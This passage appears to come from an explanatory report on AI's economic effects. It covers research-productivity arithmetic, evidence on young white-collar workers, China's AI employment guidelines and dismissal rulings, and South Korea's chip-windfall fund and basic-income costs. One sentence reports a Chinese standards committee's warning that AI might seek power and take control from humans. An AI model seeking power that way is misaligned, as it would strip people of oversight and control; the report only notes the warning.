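Warsh's case for the first scenario is that AI might help to think of new inventions, as well as making office work faster. Electricity and the internal combustion engine made decades of further inventions possible, but people had to think of them. He said a wider flow of new ideas could keep the economy growing much faster than it has in the past, according to EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* (2026).

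Suppose a factory produces 20 per cent more after replacing its steam engine with electric motors. Once every factory has made the change, output is 20 per cent higher, but the motors add no further growth until someone invents a new use for them. A technology that speeds up invention itself could raise the growth rate for as long as inventions keep coming faster.

The contrast with electricity is selective, because other inventions, such as microscopes and computers, did speed up research. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid maize as the invention of a method of inventing, since breeders could use it to develop new varieties for one district after another. AI would differ in how much of research it could take over, including the choice of what to try next, which earlier tools left to people.

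### The arithmetic of ideas

Warsh also said that breakthroughs had become harder to find. He cited estimates that American research effort had risen more than 20-fold since the 1930s, while the productivity of research had fallen by even more. These figures match those of Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Jones is the economist who now helps to lead the Fed's task force. They start from a simple relation:

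growth = research productivity × research effort

Growth here means growth in total factor productivity, the part of rising output that doesn't come from adding workers or machines. Research effort is spending on research and development divided by the wage of highly skilled workers, or roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. Research productivity is growth divided by research effort, or how much growth a given number of researchers produces.

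Bloom and his colleagues found that research effort in the United States had risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen about 41-fold. The growth rate was therefore a little over half what it had been (23/41 ≈ 0.56). To keep the old rate, the country would have needed 41 times as much research effort as in the 1930s.

Research productivity fell 41-fold over some seven decades, or about 5 per cent a year. At that rate it halves roughly every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort over the same period just to keep growth steady. Slowing population growth makes this harder by limiting the supply of researchers.

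This measure of research productivity assumes that an idea raises output by a constant percentage. If a typical idea instead adds a constant amount, research productivity will appear to fall even when researchers are as inventive as ever. Bloom and his colleagues therefore looked at particular products as well. They found that keeping chip density growing at the same pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and that research productivity also fell for crops and medicines. The fall is probably real, but the factor of 41 depends on how research productivity is defined.

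If AI caused a one-time, permanent doubling of effective research effort, growth would double at first. But if research gets harder as people use up the easier discoveries, they would use them up twice as fast. Research productivity would then halve in six or seven years instead of 13, and growth would drift back towards its old rate, though the country would stay richer than it would otherwise have been. Warsh's sustained acceleration requires effective research effort to keep growing faster than before. AI could achieve that if it kept improving and companies kept running more of it, which is one reason economists take recursive self-improvement seriously.

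### How much faster research can go

A doubling may also be hard to achieve. A team developing a drug might spend half of a two-year project reading, analysing data and writing, and the other half growing cells and treating patients. If AI did the first half instantly and people still had to do the second, the project would take one year. The team could finish twice as many projects, but further improvements in the AI's reading or analysis would not make it any faster.

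If AI does a share *s* of research work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research can go at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast as before.

| Share of research work that AI does instantly | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Automating the first half of a scientist's work only doubles its pace, but going from 95 to 99 per cent automation multiplies the pace by five. AI could therefore do most of the work with only a modest effect on growth, then have a very large effect as it took over the last few tasks.

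Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the general argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treated AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation and assumed that an economy can't easily replace one kind of task with another. Growth then depends on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve, however well machines do the others. The price of what machines make also falls as they make more of it, so owners of machines don't necessarily take a growing share of income. This gives some theoretical support to Warsh's first scenario, in which workers share the gains. The chapter also covers the opposite extreme, in which machines can do every task in producing ideas. Human labor then no longer constrains growth, which under some assumptions accelerates without limit.

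Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti quantify the slow version in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They estimated how automation had contributed to past American growth and used the results to calibrate a model in which machines gradually take over both production and research. In the model, growth accelerates slowly over the next 75 years. Output is only about 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about 19 per cent higher by 2060. Jones is on leave at an AI company and has little commercial reason to publish such cautious figures, which should ease Warnock's concern, at least in his case.

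Jones and Tonetti's dates depend mainly on whether past automation is a good guide to the speed of future automation. If AI learns new tasks much faster than earlier machines took them over, the dates are too late. The limit of 1/(1 − *s*) also assumes that the number of researchers and the way they work stay fixed. Workers whom AI displaces elsewhere could move into laboratories and do more of the research that still needs people. Researchers could also run thousands of simulations to avoid some of the slow experiments. Neither change helps much where the remaining delay is physical, as when doctors must wait five years to learn whether patients survive.

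### What the employment data show

Fed officials mostly expect AI to affect jobs as earlier technologies did. John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, said he did not believe in long-term structural unemployment, because past gains in productivity had not caused it. According to FedScoop, Warsh told a House committee that there would be "more labor" and more wages if AI followed prior trends, but added that this shock was probably larger.

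The clearest sign of trouble is among the youngest workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It grouped occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of a job's tasks the technology can do, and compared workers of different ages at the same firms. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older people in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Their August 2026 follow-up, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found no widespread displacement, but put employment of young people in the most exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers.

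A report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. The report calls AI a possible cause, but a comparison with the pre-pandemic trend can't establish that it was, because it doesn't account for the hiring spree of 2021 and 2022 or the sharp rise in interest rates that followed.

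Work on individual firms supports the point about hiring. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger studied résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms. Junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI fell relative to other firms, mainly because the adopters hired fewer juniors.

Studies from abroad have found smaller effects. In *Generative AI* (2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than elsewhere since late 2022, but it detected no fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Canadian employers had also hired fewer young people in jobs with little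 exposure to AI. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. Their *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found that two years after the release of ChatGPT, any average effect on pay or hours was no larger than a per cent or two.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Suppose a firm has 1,000 staff, loses a tenth of them each year and normally hires 100 replacements. If it hires only 80, it has 980 staff after a year, a fall of 2 per cent that a statistician could easily miss, but graduates looking for work see a fifth fewer openings. If all the recruits are 22 and the hiring cut lasts four years, the firm ends up with a fifth fewer people aged 22 to 25 but only about 7 per cent fewer staff overall. The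 Stanford team's large gap and the Banque de France's steady headcount can therefore both be right. French law also makes it costly to dismiss people on permanent contracts, so French firms that want fewer staff have a strong reason to begin by hiring less.

The comparison group matters too. Suppose employers hire 12 per cent fewer young people in exposed jobs and 9 per cent fewer in other jobs. Only the 3-point difference can plausibly be attributed to AI, and the rest looks like a weak market for beginners generally. The Canadian finding fits this pattern. The Stanford team's comparison of workers within the same firm rules out some other explanations, such as a bad year for a particular employer, but not all of them. For example, a firm that hired too many young programmers in 2021 might now be cutting back on that same group.

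If the early harm is in hiring, the usual safety net doesn't reach the people affected. American unemployment insurance generally requires recent earnings, so a graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim it. She may not appear in counts of layoffs or benefit claims, and if she stops looking for work, the official unemployment rate excludes her too.

Productivity studies differ for a related reason, which is that they measure different stages of production. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. A study that measured only lines of code would have reported a much larger gain. The bottleneck arithmetic would predict this gap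 between coding and releases. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and releases come out 1.3 times as fast, coding would have to be about 36 per cent of the work of producing a release, with design, review and testing making up the rest. By that rough estimate, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56 per cent.

National statistics are less direct evidence of AI's effects. Warsh said that US productivity growth had been reasonably strong in recent quarters but "hasn't yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside". It may take years to be sure whether it has. *Productivity growth and the challenge of real-time policymaking* (Williams, 2026) describes understanding structural change while it happens as one of the most fundamental challenges policymakers face.

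So far the data fit a mild, early form of the second scenario, confined largely to people starting out in office jobs. The data also fit the first scenario, if those people find other work and the productivity gains spread. The third scenario depends mostly on investors, and a crash would be hard to predict from employment data.

### When no group of workers is unexposed

These studies estimate the effect of AI by comparing people whose work it can do with people whose work it can't. The method works only while there are enough people in the second group, which is assumed to be unaffected. If AI exceeded people at most work, that group would be affected too, and the measured gap between the groups might shrink even as the damage grew.

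Current results also reflect how little most employers have changed. Economists at the San Francisco conference described the use of AI as "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking, and said that firms, rather than the technology, determine how quickly AI is adopted. A small effect on employment could mean that AI has little ability to replace people or that companies have barely begun to reorganise around it, and data on total employment can't show which. Rising wages wouldn't settle the question either, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages can rise for years before they collapse.

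A better early signal would be whether people or AI get the new tasks that, in Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, bring back human labour. If companies give most of these tasks to AI from the start, the jobs that Warsh's second scenario assumes will follow the "frictions" may not appear. Job advertisements could show part of this, but they cover only the tasks that employers still offer to people, so the Fed would also need to ask companies which work they had never offered to a person.

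## China's plan to protect employment as AI spreads

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, sets targets for how quickly companies adopt AI, whereas the Federal Reserve takes that speed as given. The council published its "AI Plus" policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, on 26 August 2025 to "reshape the paradigms of human production and life", as translated by the newsletter Sinocism.

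The State Council wants uptake of new intelligent devices, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It aims for the whole country to have entered an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035.

Local governments can set tougher goals. Chongqing, a municipality of about 32 million people in western China, promised in its December 2025 AI Plus action plan to pass 70 per cent in 2026, a year before the national deadline, and 80 per cent in 2027.

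These percentages depend heavily on what officials count. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported on 10 October 2026 that AI adoption across key industries had passed 80 per cent (*China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances*, 2026). Two weeks later, it reported that adoption at the end of 2025 was more than 30 per cent among manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, or about $3 million (*China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances*, 2026). Both figures can be true because they cover different firms and dates. A company where one accountant uses a chatbot might also count the same as one that runs a production line with AI. In *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* (2026), a review of research on AI and inequality, the Peking University economists Li Lixing and Wang Anqi call for better measures of actual adoption.

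### How employment entered the policy

In its AI Plus policy, the State Council had already asked for training in AI skills and stronger assessment of employment risks, as Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document* notes. In January 2026 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security promised a separate document on AI and jobs. In the 2026 government work report, an annual statement to the legislature, the premier then promised more effective help for employment as the country adapts to AI.

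In June the State Council issued a five-year plan for its "employment-first" strategy. The plan's minimum requirement is to avoid mass unemployment, and it promises a job for at least one person in every household where nobody works. It also sets a target of 10 million subsidised training places a year, according to Zhang Ying's legal analysis *人工智能就业风险审查* (2026). That is about one place a year for every 47 of China's roughly 470 million urban workers.

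At a ministry press conference on 10 October, vice minister Li Zhong announced an initiative to promote employment in response to AI. Officials reported 10.52 million new urban jobs in nine months, almost 88 per cent of the year's target, and average urban unemployment of 5.2 per cent from January to August. These figures show no general crisis, but they are a poor guide to how people new to the job market are doing. In August 2025 the official unemployment rate for non-students aged 16 to 24 was 18.9 per cent.

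On 23 October the State Council's General Office published its guidelines on AI and employment, *关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见* (2026), which it had signed a week earlier. Two days before publication, the office and its Communist Party counterpart had called for fully implementing AI Plus in every industry, according to a National Business Daily headline. Local officials thus received instructions in the same week to spread AI and to cushion its effects.

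### One factory and the six areas

The General Office sets out 18 tasks in six areas but attaches no budget, deadline or penalty to any of them. Zhang Ying points out that the document is neither a law nor an administrative regulation, so it mainly guides officials and public spending, though judges may consider it.

Suppose a car headlamp factory in Chongqing employs 400 people, 40 of whom inspect finished lamps for scratches and leaking seals. The manager wants cameras and an AI model to do most of the checking, which would leave work for 12 inspectors.

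*Job creation.* These measures require nothing of the manager. The General Office wants eastern provinces to develop core AI industries, and central and western ones to take on related work such as labelling data and making devices. Chongqing might therefore attract a data-labelling firm, where former inspectors could mark scratches on photographs. The General Office also wants officials to recognise new occupations and expand demand for existing ones such as AI trainer, a person who improves an AI system's answers. *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026), an article in the newspaper 新京报 (Beijing News), describes a customer-service agent at the retailer JD.com who became an AI trainer after nearly ten years of answering customers. JD.com says thousands of its agents have changed or upgraded their jobs in the past two years. A headlamp factory has fewer such jobs, and an inspector can't learn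 the skills of the engineers recruiters most want in a few months.

To make AI adoption employment-friendly, the General Office says firms should use AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous. In labour-intensive industries, it says officials should be cautious about the scope, intensity and pace of adoption. It doesn't list those industries, so the manager can't tell whether headlamp manufacturing is included. It also encourages firms to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them move to other jobs. No national policy document had used the term before, according to 经济日报's *AI时代如何平衡创新和就业* (2026).

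The guidelines don't specify how long the buffer should last or how much workers should be paid during it. A subtitle translator in Guangdong, whom Beijing News calls Ms Guo, negotiated a one-month buffer when her employer handed her work over to AI. If each inspector in the factory costs 7,000 yuan a month, keeping 28 of them for three extra months costs 588,000 yuan. A competitor can save that money by offering no buffer, without breaking any rule.

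When officials review AI projects involving market access, meaning the rules on who may enter a line of business, they should also assess the risk to employment if the shock could be large. For other AI projects, they should do so as circumstances allow. Beijing News points out that the General Office has set no threshold for a large shock and has not created a new approval for all AI projects. Some uses of AI, such as cameras on an existing production line, might therefore never be reviewed.

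Earlier local assessments suggest how the system could work. By the end of November 2025, Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang province, had assessed 13 major projects. Developers submitted their own estimates, labour officials checked them, and outside experts sometimes took part. Officials postponed one electricity project partly because it would support too little local employment. They found that another would need AI specialists from elsewhere, and began to plan training. The assessments influenced decisions, but in these two cases officials were concerned about too few new jobs or too few qualified people, not about AI replacing existing workers.

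*Skills.* Local governments should design courses around demand in the AI field and encourage graduates, migrant workers and unemployed people to attend. Shanghai already offers a 40-hour course in AI skills, with at most half of it online. The inspectors can apply for such courses, but the factory doesn't have to give them time off. Workers also need jobs to go to after training. JD.com plans to send 700,000 front-line workers to more than 120 vocational schools to learn to maintain and repair robots, but Zhang Ying reports that robot maintenance will probably provide only about 10,000 jobs, or one for every 70 of these workers.

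*Employment services.* The city should offer eligible displaced workers career advice, training, job referrals and help with starting a business. It should also pay unemployment insurance promptly and in full. The Social Insurance Law already requires the city to pay these benefits, so the October guidelines mostly restate an existing duty. Under existing law, an inspector qualifies if she and her employer have contributed for at least a year, she lost her job involuntarily, and she has registered as unemployed and is looking for work, but only about half of China's urban workers contribute.

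*Labour and social protection.* The General Office wants officials to make the factory obey the law on pay, rest and safety for the 12 inspectors who stay to work alongside the machine. Officials should also act against employers who use algorithms to discriminate or invade workers' privacy. If one of the 28 others starts delivering meals, the state should encourage her to join the employees' pension scheme. The General Office also wants to expand trials of injury insurance for platform workers. It says the state should use the "dividends" of AI to protect employment and living standards, but it names no tax, fund or payment for this. The factory's owners therefore keep the 2.35 million yuan a year they save on wages, minus ordinary taxes and the cost of the system.

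*Risk monitoring.* Government departments should share data on AI and employment, survey which jobs AI creates and replaces, and include AI in their plans for preventing mass unemployment. The General Office tells them to draw on existing resources for new research centres. Jiangsu province, which issued its own measures in September, wants to use industrial electricity consumption and wage payments as early signals. Wage data could reveal the inspectors' departure if officials noticed that 28 of 400 salaries had stopped, but electricity data would not, because the factory would still be making headlamps.

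### What courts and arbitrators have decided

Employers have legal duties when they dismiss someone. Zhang Ying describes three cases, each from a different city, in which tribunals ruled that replacing a worker with AI did not justify the dismissal.

A financial technology company in Hangzhou employed a worker surnamed Zhou to supervise quality checks on AI models for 25,000 yuan a month. It offered Zhou an ordinary operations job at 15,000 yuan a month, and dismissed Zhou when they couldn't agree. The company did not say until arbitration that AI could now do all the checking. It relied on Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law, which lets an employer end a contract, with 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay, if a "major change in objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that introducing AI was the company's business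 decision, so it did not count as such a change. The court awarded Zhou more than 260,000 yuan, over ten months of the old salary.

A Guangzhou court reached the same result for a graphic designer surnamed Wei, whose employer had eliminated the job after adopting AI drawing software. The company still employed designers in a broader role, had offered Wei no training in working with AI, and had negotiated only about severance pay. In Beijing, an arbitration panel ruled in favor of a map-data collector whose employer had automated the work. It reasoned that an employer can foresee and control its own adoption of AI, and may not shift the risk to workers by dismissing them.

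Zhang Ying draws three tests from these decisions: whether the post has permanently disappeared, whether the employer has exhausted training and transfers, and whether its offer was reasonable. These tests are far more demanding than anything the General Office asks of firms. But Chinese courts don't generally have to follow earlier rulings, and these decisions come from only three cities.

The tests are also fairly easy to avoid. An employer can cite poor performance or a reorganisation instead of AI, and the court will then mostly check whether the employer followed the correct procedure. An employer can also cut ten posts to three, so that the occupation survives but seven people lose their jobs. Zhang Ying warns that a company that admits AI is the reason may be worse off in court than one that hides it. Compensation also doesn't replace a career, and more than a year after the dismissal,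 Zhou had not found a comparable job.

The headlamp factory could also use Article 41 of the same law, which covers collective layoffs, generally of at least 20 people, and lists "major technological innovation" among the permitted grounds. The firm must first try to change the workers' contracts. It must also consult the union or all staff, report its plan to labour officials and pay severance. The law as written may therefore make it easier for the manager to justify replacing 28 inspectors together than replacing one.

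### Why the plan says nothing about superhuman AI

In the guidelines, the General Office calls employment "the most basic" part of people's livelihoods. It treats displacement as depending on how, where and how quickly firms use AI, and wants the state to steer them. It sees fast adoption and full employment as compatible if officials manage the transition well. Wang Song, who teaches economics at the Communist Party's Central Party School, makes a similar argument in Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). He discusses the "Engels' pause", a period in early industrial Britain when output grew while workers' wages stagnated, and attributes such pauses to the way people organise production around a technology, not to the technology itself.

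The General Office doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or any date by which machines might match people. The AI Plus targets measure how widely people use AI, not how capable it is. Chinese officials have discussed more advanced AI, but not in employment policy. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of AGI. In September 2024 a national committee on cybersecurity standards warned that AI might one day seek power and try to take control from humans.

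Almost every measure in the plan helps people move to another job, so the omission would matter most in Korinek and Suh's bad case, where machines can do every task. The only remaining protection would then be temporary unemployment insurance and the unspecified use of AI's dividends. Zhang Ying still considers the General Office's use of the term "unemployment buffer period" an important change, because it suggests that policymakers no longer assume new technology will automatically create enough jobs of equal quality.

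### Can adoption be fast and displacement slow?

The adoption targets don't require firms to replace anyone. If the factory uses cameras to flag suspicious lamps and keeps all 40 inspectors, Chongqing can still count it as an adopter. But AI Plus promises a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces, which means much higher output from the same labour. If 12 inspectors can do the work of 40, the factory must sell more than three times as many headlamps to need all 40. Some factories might increase sales that much, but a whole industry would struggle to.

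A slower route is to leave jobs vacant when people retire or resign. If a fifth of the inspectors left each year, the factory would go from 40 to 12 in a little over five years without dismissing anybody. If only a tenth left each year, it would take more than eleven years. Chinese manufacturers have some room to do this because the working-age population is shrinking. Lou Lingtong, who runs a robotics company in Zhejiang, told Beijing News that clothing firms constantly need new workers because of retirement and turnover. The people who would have taken the vacant jobs lose out, as in the hiring data from the United States and France. Bao Chunlei, a researcher at a Chinese labour-science academy, says companies may adjust by freezing recruitment.

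A government could also require companies to keep people. Jiangsu is exploring a minimum share of human participation in labour-intensive industries but has not published a percentage. Under a 50 per cent minimum, the factory would keep eight more inspectors than the manager planned. It would also have to pay for work that the cameras already did, losing some of the productivity that AI Plus is supposed to deliver.

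In *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (Cai, 2025), the economist Cai Fang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that the state should guide AI development so that replacing workers is not its motive. He reasons that cutting labour is not the only way to raise productivity, and that productivity is not the only purpose of innovation. He accepts that AI may create fewer jobs than it destroys, and that the new jobs may arrive after the old ones disappear. Wei Qijia, a researcher at a government information centre, suggests regulating displacement that is unnecessary and brings no corresponding benefit to society, according to Yicai Global. The distinction is sensible because some automation saves a company a little money but adds almost nothing to output. It would be difficult to apply, because officials would have to judge each system's benefits from figures that the company itself supplies.

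Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, is more confident that the state can manage the pace of AI development. He told Beijing Daily that the internet's main value was connecting people, whereas AI stands out for its ability to replace them. He still thinks China has no need to exaggerate the danger, because the government can regulate that pace and tourism and modern services keep adding jobs. Cai also sees services as a source of jobs, particularly those for which demand grows strongly as prices fall or incomes rise. Elderly care might be one example. But these jobs would help a displaced inspector only if they were in her city, paid enough to live on, and became available at about the time she lost her job.

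Neither economist explains how Beijing would stop local officials from putting adoption first. Chongqing's promise to beat the national schedule has a number and a date, so officials can show success on it much more easily than on their duty to handle labour-intensive industries cautiously, which has no target or deadline. The most useful change would be to measure the employment goal in a similar way, such as by counting how many displaced workers have jobs at similar pay a year later. The surveys that the General Office has ordered could supply the data.

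Outside China, The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs a national priority* calls the June plan's job monitoring a "political hedge" behind the country's AI expansion. That fairly describes the motive, given the State Council's stated fear of mass unemployment. But a hedge should also limit the damage when things go wrong, and so far the General Office has mainly arranged to detect harm to jobs. Zhang Ying expects ministries and local governments to turn employment assessments into practical compliance requirements within a year or two.

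In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai calls for larger reforms, to social welfare and to household registration, which ties many public services to a person's official place of residence. An inspector who came to Chongqing from a village in another province may have a weaker claim to help there than a registered resident. Treating them equally would cost the city money, and the October guidelines provide no funding.

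## South Korea's proposal to share AI profits

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has been more specific than China's guidelines, which refer to the "dividends" of AI without saying who would pay them. In an interview *The Economist* published on 10 June 2026, he said "a portion of excess profits" should go to ordinary citizens and called for "new mechanisms such as a basic income grant", according to Herald Corp's *Lee says odds of his own imprisonment or impeachment are 'pretty high'*.

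Six months later South Korea had a new law and a fund of 201.5 trillion won (about $152 billion), though neither does quite what Lee described. The money comes from taxes that people and companies already owed, not from a levy on excess profits, and the fund does not pay a dividend to every resident.

### What Lee and his ministers said

AI profits are unusually easy to identify in South Korea because Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, a type of chip that AI data centres need in huge quantities. Both companies' earnings reached records in 2026, and Samsung's staff and managers were soon in dispute over how to share the company's profits.

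The president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, turned this into a national argument on 11 May, when he proposed on Facebook that part of the gains be returned to all citizens as a "national dividend". He described the source of the money sometimes as "excess tax revenue" and sometimes as "excess profit". According to *Conflicting messages on 'excess profits' sow public confusion* (Yoon and Jeon, 2026), President Lee wrote two days later that Kim had meant tax revenue, and accused some news outlets of distorting the idea. It adds that Bloomberg corrected its first story, which had emphasised profits and which some people blamed for a sharp fall in Korean shares.

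Investors had reason to care whether the government meant to share "excess tax revenue" or "excess profit". Suppose a chipmaker earns 60 trillion won more than in a normal year. It already owes 16.5 trillion of that in corporate tax, at the top rate of 27.5 per cent including the local part. Sharing "excess tax revenue" only means deciding how to spend that money. To share "excess profit", the government would also have to take some of the other 43.5 trillion, which belongs to the company and its shareholders.

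Lee seemed to reject the second course on 8 June. *President urges prudent approach on sharing excess corporate gains* (Yi, 2026) quotes him as saying "Companies will flee Korea" if it alone made them share their profits with the public. He wanted an international discussion first. Meanwhile, he preferred to invest the extra tax revenue in long-term growth rather than pay down the national debt.

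The *Economist* interview appeared two days later and sounded like a reversal. Lee's office quickly explained that he had not meant any specific company and was describing a challenge the country might one day face. Financial News' *李대통령 "AI발 초과이익 국민에 돌려주기 위해 기본소득 같은 새 메커니즘 필요"* (2026) interpreted his remarks to mean that it was too early to distribute AI wealth, but that Korea should think about it for the long term. On that reading, the two statements are compatible, but they commit him to very little because he set no date or condition for distribution.

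Lee's economic argument for a basic income was that it would support consumer spending, according to Yoon and Jeon. If income moves from workers to owners of capital, who tend to save more of it, companies may be able to make more than people can afford to buy. Cash payments would restore some of the lost demand. The argument holds if labour's share of income falls, even if machines don't surpass people.

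Kim Min-seok, then the prime minister, went a little further on 24 June at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian, China. He said the government had no firm answer yet on how to distribute the chipmakers' large profits, Financial News reported. Linking the wealth from AI to a basic income was one idea he was considering. He thought Korea had a duty to try this as an experiment and tell other countries about its advantages and drawbacks. He described no design or budget for the experiment, and he had left office by 5 July.

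### The fund that came out of it

On that day the government and the ruling Democratic Party agreed to put the tax windfall from the chip boom into a new fund (Yi, *Government eyes new fund to invest tax windfall from AI-driven chip boom*, 2026). Lee confirmed the plan on 13 July and said the money would go to future industries and policies for younger people (The Korea Times, *Lee says will create 'future response' fund using extra tax revenue*, 2026). The decision to use tax revenue ended the argument about excess profits for the time being.

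On 21 August, officials explained how the fund would work. According to 이 (2026), in *‘150조원+α’ 미래대응기금 신설된다…추가·초과세수 적립하고 교부금도 55년만에 개편*, they would estimate the ten-year trend in internal taxes (national taxes other than customs duties) and put revenue above that trend into the fund. Revenue above the budget forecast could go in too. For example, if the trend is 350 trillion won and the budget forecast is 500 trillion, the fund would get 150 trillion. If the tax office then collected 520 trillion, up to 20 trillion more would be available.

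If officials recalculate the formula's trend each year, a few boom years will raise it, and the same tax revenue will look less exceptional. Payments into the fund could then shrink even if chipmakers paid as much tax as before.

Some of the windfall would otherwise have gone to schools. Local education offices have been entitled to 20.79 per cent of internal taxes, which would be about 33 trillion won of the 158.5 trillion that the government expected above the trend in 2027. Jun (2026) reports in *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund* that the August plan included an overhaul of that formula. The change is defensible because Korea has fewer pupils every year, but local schools bear part of the cost.

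Parliament passed the fund on 2 December along with the 2027 budget of 825 trillion won, which Korea Pro's *South Korea’s 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026) puts at 13.3 per cent above the original budget for 2026. 임 (2026), in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*, gives the final figures. Programmes will receive about 39 trillion won in the first year:

- 13.7 trillion for growth industries
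- 9.8 trillion for the regions
- 9.0 trillion for education and talent
- 6.4 trillion for young people

Another 129.2 trillion stays in reserve for later investment and for years when tax revenue falls.

The government had wanted the fund to pay more cash. Its September plan set aside 7 trillion won for seven programmes of direct support, 1.6 trillion more than for AI competitiveness, according to *45조 미래대응기금, AI보다 현금지원에 1.6조 더 쏟았다* (임 and 이, 2026). The largest was a child allowance of 200,000 won a month, or up to 300,000 in some regions. Kim Woo-cheol, who teaches taxation at the University of Seoul, objected that income support does little to prepare the country for the future and that the fund would be better spent on education and training. He is right if AI leaves people with work to train for, but if it doesn't, the country would prepare better by supporting incomes.

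The December agreement moved the child allowance and grants for births and marriages to the ordinary budget or other funds. This makes sense for payments that families expect every month, but the payments no longer depend directly on AI wealth. The opposition People Power Party had wanted to repay government debt with the windfall, according to The Korea Times, and it won a clause that allows ministers to redeem bonds with the fund's spare money. Ministers had proposed that they could change a major spending item by up to 30 per cent without parliament's approval. The limit is now 20 per cent, or 800 billion won on an item of 4 trillion.

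### A levy on excess profits

Under the kind of levy Lee seemed to suggest, the government would define a normal profit, tax each company's profit above that level, and divide the proceeds among residents.

As an illustration, if companies made 100 trillion won of excess profits, a 10 per cent levy would raise 10 trillion won. That would give each of 51 million residents about 196,000 won a year, or 16,000 won a month. Paying everyone 150,000 won a month would cost about 92 trillion won a year, of which the levy would cover 11 per cent. Covering the full amount would require a levy of about 92 per cent of the excess profits.

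Excess profits in 2027 could be much larger than 100 trillion won, since the government expects more than that in extra tax alone. But even if they reached 500 trillion won, a 10 per cent levy would fund only a little over half of the 150,000 won monthly payment. That payment, about 7 per cent of a full-time minimum wage, would also be too little to live on. The basic welfare benefit for a person living alone was roughly 820,000 won a month in 2026. Paying that to every resident, including children, would cost about 500 trillion won a year, or three-fifths of the 2027 budget.

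Shareholders would pay the levy first. Foreigners own about half of Samsung's shares, which makes the idea attractive to Korean voters but not to the investors Lee wants to bring to Korea. The National Pension Service is also a large shareholder, so future Korean pensioners would contribute too. Workers would bear part of the cost if the companies responded by investing less or giving smaller pay rises.

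### A public fund that pays dividends

The state could instead buy shares and pay residents from the returns. Taxpayers in the boom years would provide the capital, because the government would invest money it could have spent on services or tax cuts. Residents in later years would receive the income, and the capital would remain for those after them.

This method is slow. Norway invests its oil revenue in a fund of foreign shares, bonds and property, and aims to spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year, roughly the return it expects after inflation. If Korea spent the same share of its 129.2 trillion won reserve, it could pay each resident about 76,000 won a year. A fund that paid everyone 150,000 won a month indefinitely would need about 3,060 trillion won, more than the Korean economy produced in 2025.

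A fund can also lose money, particularly if it buys shares late in a boom. It would be a mistake for Korea's fund to hold mainly Samsung and SK hynix, because their share prices would tend to fall in the same years as their tax payments. Foreign shares would spread the risk and give Koreans a claim on the profits of American AI companies, which the Korean government may find hard to tax. That claim is probably the best argument for a fund in a country that sells chips but pays foreign companies for much of the AI it uses.

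The political danger is that every government will be tempted to draw on a large pool of money. Alaska's governor cut the state's dividend by about half in 2016 when oil revenue collapsed, and politicians have fought over its size ever since.

### Cash payments from ordinary taxes

In the last method, the government pays everyone the same amount and raises an existing tax to cover it. This doesn't require a definition of excess or years of saving. Suppose that average income is 30 million won per resident and that a new flat tax takes 6 per cent of all income. The tax would raise enough to pay each resident 1.8 million won a year, or 150,000 won a month.

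| Annual income (won) | New tax | Payment | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.8 million | +1.8 million |
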